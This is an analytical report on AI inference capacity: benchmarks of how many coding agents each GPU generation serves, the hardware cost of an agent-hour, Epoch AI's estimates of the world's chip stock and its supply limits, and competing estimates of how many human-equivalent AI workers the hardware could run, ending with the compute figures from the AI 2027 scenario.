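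The comparison is imperfect because the B300 also has faster 4-bit arithmetic and the two systems had different loads. It is also unclear why much less of the B200s' input was already cached in HBM, since both systems had room for an average of about 112,000 tokens per session. One plausible explanation is that each chip keeps its own caches in this set-up, so a few sessions with several hundred thousand tokens can overfill a B200 more easily than a B300, even if a neighbouring chip has space.

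More agents per chip doesn't necessarily mean cheaper agents. SemiAnalysis found that the B200 and B300 delivered similar throughput per dollar spent on owning and running them. Even the H200 was competitive with the B200 on cost when it served only a few sessions, but it fell behind as the load grew because moving caches to and from ordinary memory caused long delays. The 41-fold gap in AA-AgentPerf therefore applies to heavily loaded systems and would be much smaller for a company with a handful of agents.

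Smaller servers sometimes beat racks. Quilici and colleagues found that for MiniMax M3, a model with 432 billion weights, eight-chip B200 and B300 servers had higher throughput per dollar than the GB200 and GB300 racks. The software that assigns requests to chips could become the bottleneck in the racks, and nobody had yet tuned the model to run across so many chips.

### How much depends on tuning

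Nvidia's engineers supplied the GB300 configuration for the first AA-AgentPerf results. Artificial Analysis built the configurations for the H200 and AMD's MI355X, and cautioned that these might have more room for improvement. The difference matters because software can change the results as much as a new generation of chips can.

Quilici and colleagues describe a fix to AMD's software that raised the share of input found in the cache from 5.6% to 96% on the same recorded sessions. The software had been finding most of the matching caches but discarding them because a small piece was missing. A scheduling change to SGLang, a widely used serving program, raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's output by 141%, but it also lengthened the median wait for the first token from 36.5 to 59 seconds. That wait would fail every AA-AgentPerf service level, so higher throughput doesn't always mean more agents at an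 acceptable speed.

Comparisons between AMD and Nvidia vary especially widely from test to test. Callahan gives the MI355X 3,551 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens per second, about one twenty-sixth of the GB300's figure. But in an AgentX comparison using the model GLM 5.3, SemiAnalysis found that the MI355X produced 17,397 tokens per second per chip and the B300 18,357, both at 82 tokens per second per user. The MI355X was 43% cheaper per token. The tests differ in model, workload and system size, so they don't show exactly how much of the 26-fold gap was due to software, but the chips themselves probably don't account for most of it.

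Older chips have a similar disadvantage. NVIDIA reports that the GB300 has up to 80 times the H200's throughput per megawatt with Kimi K3, but SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* notes that the H200's generation lacks software tuned for that model. It calls such a gap "partly a generation gap in engineering attention". The measured gap is still the relevant one for a company choosing hardware today, because it can only run software that exists. But better software might let an H200 serve more than 1.4 agents, so estimates of the world's total chip capacity should not treat that figure as a fixed limit.

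Artificial Analysis's power figures also count only the electricity used by the GPUs and their memory, excluding the CPUs, network and cooling. If those used as much power as the GPUs, a megawatt supplied to the building would support about 31,000 agents on GB300s instead of 61,400. Including this equipment would also change the comparison with the H200, which needs 41 times as many chips to serve the same number of agents.

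All of these results are for open models. Quilici and colleagues believe that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is about the size of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, and use it as a stand-in for them. Kimi K3 is too large for a single eight-chip B200 server. If their guess is right, a chip running Anthropic's models would probably serve fewer agents than one running DeepSeek V4 Pro, although Anthropic's own software may be better than publicly available software.

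### The hardware cost of an agent-hour

Dividing the hourly rent of a chip by the number of agents it serves gives the hardware cost of an agent-hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of a B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November. The GB300 rack uses the same generation of GPU, so this is a reasonable stand-in for the price of one of its chips:

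$$\frac{\$10.85\ \text{per chip-hour}}{57.5\ \text{agents per chip}} \approx \$0.19\ \text{per agent-hour}$$

An eight-hour agent-workday would thus cost about $1.50. AgentX gives a similar figure despite its longer sessions. The B300 run had 384 sessions on eight chips, or 48 per chip, which works out to about $0.23 per session-hour, though with no guarantee of speed.

The same calculation for the H200, at $6.88 an hour and 1.4 agents per chip, gives $4.91 per agent-hour. This probably reflects the test more than the chip. Customers pay almost two thirds as much for an H200 as for a B300, which would make little sense if the H200 had only one forty-first of the B300's capacity on every workload. They presumably use it for training, smaller models or lighter loads.

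The 19-cent figure applies only if the chip is always full. At the 15 to 22% utilisation that imec reports for internal coding tools, the cost rises to between $0.86 and $1.26 per agent-hour. Running agents faster also raises the cost. In the GLM 5.3 test, raising the speed from 82 to 145 tokens per second cut a B300's throughput by 44%. Because each agent also used tokens 1.8 times as fast, the chip could serve only about a third as many agents, which would roughly triple the cost of an agent-hour.

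## How fast inference capacity is growing, and what limits it

The number of agents the world can run depends on how many chips exist and how many agents each chip serves. Chip makers rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from company accounts, media reports and analysts' figures, and shares the estimates in an open database.

### Counting chips from revenue

For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts with the revenue from AI computing hardware that the company reports every quarter. It splits this revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price:

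$$\text{chips sold} = \frac{\text{revenue} \times \text{share from that model}}{\text{average price}}$$

For example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from Blackwell chips in the three months to January 2025. Epoch AI puts the price of a GB200 chip at $33,000 to $42,000, which implies sales of 260,000 to 330,000 chips. Two of those three months fall in the last calendar quarter of 2024, so about 200,000 of those sales should fall in that quarter. Epoch AI's table lists 201,198 for that quarter.

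Price is the weakest part of the calculation, because large buyers negotiate discounts and some of the revenue pays for other server parts. One good check is a disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals are within 3% of each other, but the method seems to attribute too many sales to the older generation. A Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed of an H100, so if Huang's round numbers are exact, the wrong split makes the estimate of total computing power about 7% too low.

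The evidence for other companies is weaker. Google buys its own TPU chips through the chip designer Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates Google's total payments to Broadcom, and the price of each chip from its production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. Epoch AI relies mainly on one disclosure of sales volumes for Amazon, and on outside analysts for Huawei.

Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's database span about a factor of two, though Nvidia's are narrower. For the first quarter of 2024, the database lists 550,000 H100s and H200s, with an interval of 467,000 to 647,000, and for one new TPU model later that year, 40,000, with an interval of 16,000 to 72,000. Growth rates are more reliable than these ranges suggest, because a price estimate that is 10% too high in both years lowers both counts by the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged.

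To add up different chips, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. A TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By this measure, companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

### Sales, stock and capacity for agents

Forecasters sometimes quote growth rates for AI compute that measure different things:

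| What is growing | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | about 2.5× a year | since 2024 |
| Computing power of all chips sold so far | 2.6× | year to mid-2026 |
| Capacity of all chips sold so far to run agents | 4.6× | year to mid-2026 |
| Capacity of the chips sold each quarter to run agents | 3.3× | year to mid-2026 |

The first rate comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Growth was faster in 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold. The second and third rates come from Li's comparison of the stock in Q2 2025 and Q2 2026.

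When a stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, the past year's sales make up 1.6/2.6, or 62%, of it. For agent capacity, which grows 4.6-fold, the share is 3.6/4.6, or 78%. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but this makes little difference when most of the capacity is less than a year old.

If sales grow at a steady rate, the growth rate of the stock gradually approaches that rate, because recent sales far outweigh all earlier ones. This seems to be happening. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the latest estimate of 2.6-fold a year is already close to the 2.5-fold growth in sales.

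It is less clear whether sales themselves are slowing further. Stewart notes that the signs of a slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the quarter that ended in July 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in its third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. Those shipments equal a tenth of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

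### The Inference Performance Index

The 4.6-fold figure depends on the weight given to each type of chip. Li uses the Inference Performance Index, an estimate of how many agent requests a chip could handle at once if each request had 262,000 cached tokens and about 1,000 new ones.

Such long contexts make memory very important. For a model like Kimi K2.6, the cache for one such request would take up about 9 GB. After setting aside memory for its share of the weights, a GB300 chip could hold about 30 of these caches, and an H200 in an eight-chip server could hold eight. Memory size alone would give the GB300 almost four times the H200's capacity. The GB300's index rating is eight times the H200's, although its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic is much smaller.

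Nvidia's newest chips make up a much larger share of the world's capacity when it is measured by the index instead of by peak arithmetic. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that the Blackwell generation supplied about 73% of agent capacity in mid-2026 but only 50% of peak arithmetic. Blackwell chips therefore have about 2.7 times the agent capacity of other chips for the same amount of arithmetic. Google's TPU v7 supplied another 14% of agent capacity, and all other chips, including the millions of Hopper chips, supplied only 13%.

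The index's workload resembles the Claude Code sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, but its requests are nearly twice as long as the median request in those sessions. The longer requests probably favour chips with large memories.

Other evidence suggests the eightfold rating could be too low or too high. If the 41-fold gap in AA-AgentPerf were typical, older chips would count for less and capacity would have grown even faster. Rental prices suggest a much smaller gap. Eight is a reasonable figure between these extremes, but the 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 reflects only uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies sold, not uncertainty about the rating.

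The check with Kimi K3 has a similar limitation. GB300s reached about half the predicted throughput, but the check tested only that kind of chip, so we can't tell whether older chips fall short by as much. If they do, the world can run half as many agents as the index implies, but the growth rate is still 4.6. If older chips fall short by less, growth was slower than that.

### Why growth should slow

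Agent capacity grew faster than computing power because buyers were switching from Nvidia's Hopper chips to its Blackwell chips. Epoch AI expects a smaller gain from the next switch. It calculates that moving from the H200, a Hopper chip, to the GB300, a Blackwell chip, multiplies agent capacity per chip by 8, while moving from the GB300 to a Vera Rubin chip multiplies it by about 2.2.

Memory helps explain the smaller step. According to Nvidia, a Rubin chip has up to 288 GB of memory, the same as a GB300, though it can read 22 TB a second instead of 8. The switch to Blackwell also included two changes that are hard to repeat. Nvidia went from linking eight chips closely to linking 72, and it introduced 4-bit arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), there is little or no room to shrink number formats further.

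Nvidia's own figures for Rubin are much higher. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, announced a 30-fold gain, and the company's technical description of the chip gives up to 10 times Blackwell's throughput for the same energy. These gains are per unit of power, whereas Epoch AI's 2.2-fold gain is per chip. That difference could explain the gap between 30 and 2.2 only if a Rubin chip used about one fourteenth as much power as a GB300. Because the 30-fold figure comes from the most favourable output speed, 2.2 is the safer estimate for the total capacity of the world's chips.

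Recent sales already show the slowdown. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, while the stock grew 4.6-fold. If sales kept growing at that rate, the stock's growth would fall towards 3.3-fold a year too. In May, Epoch AI projected almost the same rate by a different method. It found that the arithmetic capacity of the world's AI chips was growing 3.4-fold a year and their memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and it expected the slower of the two to determine how fast inference grows in the long run.

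### Memory and packaging

An AI chip has three main parts: a logic die that does the arithmetic, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the advanced packaging that joins them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all the logic dies and packages the chips using a process called CoWoS. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. It multiplied the number of chips sold by the amount of each input in a chip and added inventories for Nvidia and AMD. It then compared the result with the supply available when production needed it, about 16 weeks before shipment for logic dies and eight weeks for packaging.

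A chip designer that needs more logic dies can outbid phone makers for some of the other 88%. But it and its direct rivals already buy almost all the memory and packaging, so suppliers have to build more factory capacity to meet extra demand.

But a large share doesn't prove a shortage. AI chips are the main use for HBM, so their makers would buy most of it even in a glut. The evidence of a packaging shortage is stronger, because Epoch AI compared use with estimated factory capacity and found the lines nearly full. For memory, it compared use with total sales, which don't show whether the factories could have made more.

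The case for a memory shortage therefore rests on other evidence. In December 2025 a Micron executive called it "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry. Epoch AI reports that demand from AI raised the price of memory for phones, cars and game consoles in 2025, which wouldn't happen if memory makers had capacity to spare. It concludes that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was "perhaps the most binding constraint" on chip production in late 2025.

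Packaging capacity has grown quickly. TSMC could package roughly 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Average capacity in 2025 was about double that of 2024, while the total computing power of new chips rose 2.7-fold. Most of the remaining factor of about 1.3 probably came from newer designs that deliver more computing power per wafer. For sales of computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, packaging capacity would have to keep nearly doubling each year, unless chip designs improve faster.

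### Power, buildings and money

Finished chips are useful only in a data centre with enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that all the AI chips sold by around the end of 2025 would draw over 10 gigawatts at full load. Cooling, networks and other equipment roughly double this, so running them all would take about 20 gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

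Leading chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the power it needs grows by 2.6/1.4, or about 1.9-fold. A supply of 20 gigawatts would then have to grow by about 17 gigawatts within a year, and by roughly twice that the year after. Grid connections and power plants are slow to expand, and Epoch AI warns that chips could sit in warehouses if the grid can't supply them.

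The delay between the delivery and use of chips has shortened for at least one large buyer, whereas it should be getting longer if power were already the main limit. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of the year. This isn't conclusive, because buyers may order chips only once they have a site ready, so a power shortage could reduce orders instead of leaving hardware idle. But a severe memory shortage would be unlikely if buyers were widely cutting orders.

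When the stock of chips grows this fast, even a short installation delay noticeably reduces how many are running. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation took one quarter, and 12 million if it took two. Building new sites takes much longer. In April 2026 Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of capacity, which will come online over multiple years.

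In late 2025, memory was probably the tightest limit on the world's supply, followed closely by packaging, with power and construction limiting particular sites and companies. The evidence for late 2026 is weaker. Broadcom's doubling of TPU shipments shows that at least one supplier could get far more memory and packaging within a few months, though some of that may have been diverted from other chip designers. Power could also matter more relative to memory as new memory factories open.

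Money may become a limit too. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, which already takes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. Their spending has been growing about 70% a year, and chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together these give growth of about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3), somewhat below the recent rate. Sustaining fourfold growth would require spending to more than double every year, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

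### How much of the stock runs agents

Many of these chips don't run agents at all. Meta and Google use large numbers of them for recommendation systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that each user sees. AI developers use others to train models and run experiments. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power at the end of 2025 show how widely it was spread:

| Developer | H100-equivalents |
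|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | probably at least 1 million |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under 2 million |
| Meta's AI lab | about 1 million |
| World, in operation | 12 to 16 million |

The first three add up to roughly 3.4 million, which is 21% of the world's operating total if installation takes one quarter and 28% if it takes two. Epoch AI gives 20 to 30%. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain, because Epoch AI has to guess how their parent companies divide chips between AI labs and other work. Even with these two included, the leading developers probably had less than half of the total.

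The share of chips that serves the leading models is smaller still. *At GTC 2026, Jensen Huang declared* cites an Epoch AI breakdown of OpenAI's computing costs in 2024, with $3.0 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1.0 billion for research, which puts inference at 31% of the total. The later estimate of 44% suggests that this share has risen, though the two figures may not cover quite the same things. Applying 44% to OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents gives about 750,000, or 5% of the chips operating worldwide. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, perhaps on another 400,000 or so, which would raise the total to about 7%.

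Multiplying the entire world stock of chips by agents per chip therefore gives a number of agents that could run only if companies stopped using the chips for training, advertising and everything else. The leading developers, however, can expand faster than the chip supply by buying or renting a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's grew roughly threefold. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

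This can't continue for long. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together start with 20% of the world's computing power and expand a third faster than the total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, they could hardly grow faster than the chip industry.

### Getting more from the same chips

The growth rates above cover only hardware. Better software and more efficient models can increase capacity further without new factories or power plants. NVIDIA reports that software updates raised the performance of GB200 chips up to fivefold within four months on tasks that need fast responses. If hardware capacity grew 3.3-fold in a year and better software doubled the output of every chip, total capacity would grow 6.6-fold.

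But software gains on a given chip eventually run out. A developer can adopt speculative decoding or a better scheduler only once, and no program can exceed the chip's peak arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. The Kimi K3 test suggests that better software could still roughly double the GB300's throughput with that model, if Li's prediction is close to the true maximum. Larger gains would require a different model or different hardware.

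Changing the model can have a larger effect. Epoch AI argues that efficiency is improving fast enough for small, cheap models to catch up quickly with today's best ones. A company that needs a fixed level of ability can then run more agents on the same chips each year and pay less for each task. For this reason, the upper bound Stewart reports for the number of agents assumes cheap models.

Developers often use the savings to run larger models, though. Kimi K3, for example, has almost three times as many weights as K2.6. For customers who always switch to the most capable model, the number of agents they can run may therefore grow more slowly than hardware capacity.

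## Estimates of how many human-equivalent workers the hardware could run

Forecasters' estimates of how many human-equivalent workers AI chips could run range from about 100,000 to 8 billion. The estimates differ partly because some count one company's chips and others count the world's. Much of the remaining difference comes from disagreement about how much computing it takes to match one person.

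All the estimates have the same basic form:

$$\text{workers} = \frac{\text{computing available}}{\text{computing needed to match one worker}}$$

A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI activity needed to match one person's working day on tasks AI can do. These tasks may be only part of that person's job.

### Matching the arithmetic of a brain

One way to estimate how much compute an AI worker needs is to estimate how many operations a human brain performs each second and assume the worker needs the same. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judged that $10^{15}$ operations per second was more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He added that the right software might be very hard to create.

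Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate for OpenAI supplies the top of the fraction. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents running its models. At their peak 8-bit speed, these could perform about $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations a day, but inference typically uses only 5 to 30% of a chip's peak. Epoch AI settled on roughly $10^{25}$ operations a day. Dividing by the number of seconds in a day and by the brain figure gives:

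$$\frac{10^{25}}{86{,}400 \times 10^{15}} \approx 116{,}000\ \text{workers}$$

Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and says it is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, which it reached by counting tokens. That ratio is wrong, because 7 million is only 70 times 100,000.

The 70-fold gap overstates the disagreement because the two calculations assume working days of different lengths. The brain calculation assigns each worker 24 hours of computing a day, while the token calculation assigns eight. If both use eight hours, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, one-twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate.

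The bigger problem with brain equivalence is that it doesn't account for existing AI models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At roughly eight tokens per second, about the speed of human thought, it would need 200 to 1,200 times fewer operations than the brain figure. This doesn't prove the brain figure wrong, because GPT-5 can't do everything a brain can, but it does mean that a company can run far more copies of GPT-5 than the brain method implies. The method is more useful for estimating how much compute a future system with all of a person's abilities would need, though a tenfold error in the brain figure would still change that estimate tenfold.

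### Reusing the chips that trained the model

Another argument is that once a model is trained, its developer can use the same cluster of chips to run copies of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, relied on this argument in 2024 when he predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Simple algebra shows how many copies to expect. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token. Training takes about six, because the chips also have to work out how to adjust each weight. If a cluster trains a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens in $T$ seconds, it performs $6ND/T$ operations per second. When it switches to running the model, it can produce:

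$$\frac{6ND/T}{2N} = \frac{3D}{T}\ \text{tokens per second}$$

The number of copies a training cluster could run doesn't depend on the size of the model, because a larger model takes more compute to run but its developer also needed a larger cluster to train it. For example, a cluster that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could produce about 5.2 million tokens per second when running that model, enough for 520,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each.

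Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used this approach for GPT-4. He assumed that training it took $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations over 115 days, or $3 \times 10^{18}$ per second. At $10^{12}$ operations per token, the training cluster could produce 3 million tokens per second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each. He expected 3 million copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. The number rises tenfold each time because he assumed that each generation would train on ten times as much data.

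These figures are probably too high for the clusters they describe. The formula is based on the assumption that chips run a model as efficiently as they train it, but much of their arithmetic capacity sits idle during decode. If a cluster used 40% of its peak in training and 12% in inference, it would run only 30% as many copies as the formula predicts. The formula also fits recent models less well, because developers now spend much of their training compute on reinforcement learning, in which the model generates text and learns from the results.

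On the other hand, a developer isn't limited to the chips that trained its model. If its agents earned more than the rent on the chips they used, it could outbid other users for much of the world's supply. A single cluster is therefore a poor guide to how many copies the developer could eventually run, unless fear of theft kept it from running its best model on other companies' machines.

Amodei based his figure of "10 to 100 times human speed" on models reading a page in a couple of seconds and writing one in about 20. If a page has 500 words, that writing speed is 33 tokens per second, roughly 30 times as fast as a person types but only four times as fast as a person thinks by Epoch AI's measure. At that speed, OpenAI's inference chips could already run more than 6 million copies of GPT-5 in late 2025. The number of copies Amodei predicted was therefore unremarkable for a large developer,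 but it was uncertain whether they would be geniuses.

### Counting tokens

Token-based estimates compare the number of tokens AI systems produce with the number a person would need to do the same work, so they don't depend on the brain figure. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 generated 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day by dividing $10^{25}$ operations by 100 to 600 billion operations per token.

Epoch AI also estimated daily tokens from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, which suggests about 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI guessed that software from outside developers used a quarter as many, bringing the total to 20 trillion. It combined the two approaches and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million per second.

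Google's models processed 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day. That figure may include tokens the models read as well as those they wrote, so it shows only that 19 trillion is a plausible order of magnitude.

The next step was to decide how many tokens make a human working day. Epoch AI first used the speed of human thought, which it put at 380 words per minute:

$$380 \times 60 \times 8 \div 0.75 \approx 240{,}000\ \text{tokens a day}$$

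Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives nearly 80 million workers. But this assumes that a token from GPT-5 achieves as much as a token's worth of human thought, which there is little reason to expect. People do some of their thinking without words, and an AI model may write thousands of tokens exploring an approach that a specialist would reject immediately.

The alternative is to count the tokens a model uses to finish a piece of work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times people on software tasks and measures how well models do on the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such work therefore takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough for 2.4 to 24 million workers.

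The two standards differ by a factor of 3 to 33. Epoch AI kept both because the right number depends on the task. For example, GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person would think while translating it. Epoch AI's combined estimate had a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. That median is close to the middle of the range from METR's tasks, so those tasks seem to have influenced it much more than thinking speed did.

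An interval that spans a factor of 750 is still useful for some purposes. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers employ around 10,000 people in total. Even 400,000 workers would be 40 times that number. If models could do all of an AI researcher's work, one company would therefore have enough hardware to run more researchers than all the leading developers employ.

The estimate is probably too high for agents, because their contexts are much longer than those of most ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's hardware would produce fewer than 19 trillion tokens a day if it ran only agents. Epoch AI acknowledges that a more sophisticated calculation would account for memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic.

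### Applying every standard to the same tokens

Many published results differ because they start from different hardware. To remove that difference, the table applies each standard to Epoch AI's estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI, and assumes an eight-hour day for each worker.

| What counts as one worker | Tokens in a working day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed (380 words per minute) | 240,000 | 79 million |
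| Davidson's rate of 10 tokens per second | 290,000 | 66 million |
| Finished software tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| An agent writing 35 tokens per second | 1 million | 19 million |
| An agent writing 100 tokens per second | 2.9 million | 6.6 million |
| Finished software tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |
| The arithmetic of a brain | 55 million | 350,000 |

The number of workers varies 230-fold across the rows, or 33-fold without the brain row, even though the chips are the same in every row. The brain row converts $10^{15}$ operations per second into tokens using the average that Epoch AI's figures imply, about 530 billion operations per token.

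The rows for agents at fixed speeds are a different kind of standard. Like agent-hours, they measure activity and not finished work.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) uses the standard of 100 tokens per second for the whole world's chips. The blog post, from March 2026, assumes 6 million H200-equivalents, with 60% used for inference. It assumes that a server with eight chips averages 1,500 tokens per second, half its peak, which is enough for 15 "digital employees". The total is 6.8 million:

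$$\frac{6{,}000{,}000 \times 0.6}{8} \times 15 \approx 6.8\ \text{million}$$

01.me cross-checks this against industry revenue. It puts AI providers' annual revenue at $90 billion and the cost of one digital employee at $864 a month for a model that charges $15 per million output tokens. If customers spent everything on output tokens at that price, they were paying for about 8.7 million digital employees.

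The agreement is partly a coincidence. The $864 covers 160 hours of work a month, but the hardware calculation reserves server capacity for each digital employee around the clock. If three or four of them shared that capacity in shifts, the same servers could support up to 28 million. The post's third method, based on electricity, gives 15.4 million from 10 gigawatts at 650 watts each. An eight-chip server shared by 15 digital employees would use about that much power per employee, so this estimate probably relies on the same throughput assumption and isn't an independent check of it.

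The throughput assumption is also doubtful. In Artificial Analysis's coding benchmark, an H200 server handled 11 agents at about 30 tokens per second each. The total of around 330 is far below the assumed 1,500, though the benchmark used a very large model. Two other factors would raise the estimate. The post includes fewer than a third of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates exist worldwide, and newer chips serve many more agents than an H200. These errors may partly cancel, but that doesn't make the total reliable.

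The post projects 72 billion digital employees by 2035. It lists 60 times as many chips and a 52-fold gain in model efficiency, which together would raise the number from 6.8 million to only 21 billion. The remaining factor of 3.4 would have to come from an improvement the post doesn't state.

### Working from the supply of memory

Epoch AI returned to the question in October 2026 with a method that doesn't need a daily token count. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start with projected shipments from 2025 through 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the main limit on chip production. They convert these shipments into a number of GB300-equivalent chips, then multiply by the number of agents each chip can serve.

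The full report is Jason Li's *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* Stewart gives its main result as 30 to 170 million agents running the leading models at the same time. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so an agent that never stops runs for as many hours as 4.2 people work:

$$\text{full-time workers} = \text{agents} \times \frac{168}{40}$$

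Stewart reports that the hardware could do the work of 140 to 720 million full-time workers, which Li and Bye round to 140 to 700 million. Each agent works the hours of 4.2 full-time workers, so Stewart's range corresponds to about 33 to 171 million agents. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, with the working hours of 8 billion people. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

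NVIDIA reported that a GB300 could serve 57.5 agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Li used that figure, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips. With that many chips, each chip would run only one to five agents using the leading models.

The estimates differ by a surprisingly large factor of 11 to 58. Model size alone would explain a factor of only about two, because Kimi K3, SemiAnalysis's stand-in for Anthropic's largest models, has less than twice as many weights as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Longer contexts, faster output or a less efficient design could account for some of the rest, or the leading models may be larger than SemiAnalysis thinks. The number of leading-model agents per chip will remain the weakest part of this estimate until the models' developers publish more.

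Most of the 33 million chips implied for 2027 didn't exist when the period began. Based on Epoch AI's count of 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s, the world's entire stock at the end of 2025 was equivalent to roughly 8 or 9 million such chips, about a quarter of that total. Li and Bye warn that slow data-centre construction could delay the use of the new chips.

The conversion to full-time workers assumes that every chip runs agents all the time. If agents used only 20% of the available hours, each would supply 34 hours a week, less than one full-time worker, and the range would fall to 28 to 144 million. Developers will also keep many chips for training and experiments. However, an agent can do several hours of a person's work in one hour. The range of 140 to 720 million therefore measures hours of activity, and the amount of work done could be higher or lower.

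Li and Bye use revenue to show how large this workforce would be. If just 20% of the computing power served paying customers at current prices, they calculate, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The top of that range is twice the bottom, as is the range of 30 to 60 million agents that Stewart reports for Claude Fable 5, so the revenue estimate probably uses that model. If it does, the implied price is about $50 per agent-hour:

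$$\frac{\$2.6\ \text{trillion}}{30\ \text{million} \times 0.2 \times 8{,}760\ \text{hours}} \approx \$50$$

Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion in October 2026 and OpenAI's was about $40 billion. The implied revenue is 25 to 50 times their combined revenue. Li and Bye expect that even if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. So companies seem to be building more capacity than they could sell at current prices if revenue kept growing at its current rate.

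But prices will probably fall. Stewart reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. If the price of an agent-hour fell that much, the same agents would bring in $200 to $400 billion. Customers who always buy the newest model would see a smaller drop, because they spend much of the saving on better performance. The estimate in the trillions is best read as a measure of how much demand would have to grow for every agent to find paid work at today's prices.

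### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a company whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. Dean (2025) supplied the hardware figures in *Compute Forecast*. He predicted that by the end of 2027 the leading company would run about 1 million copies of a superintelligent model at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power.

Dean chose 6% because he thought more researchers would be of little use without more chips for their experiments. He allocated 35% of the company's computing power to experiments and 20% to training. He estimated that the company could have run several times as many copies.

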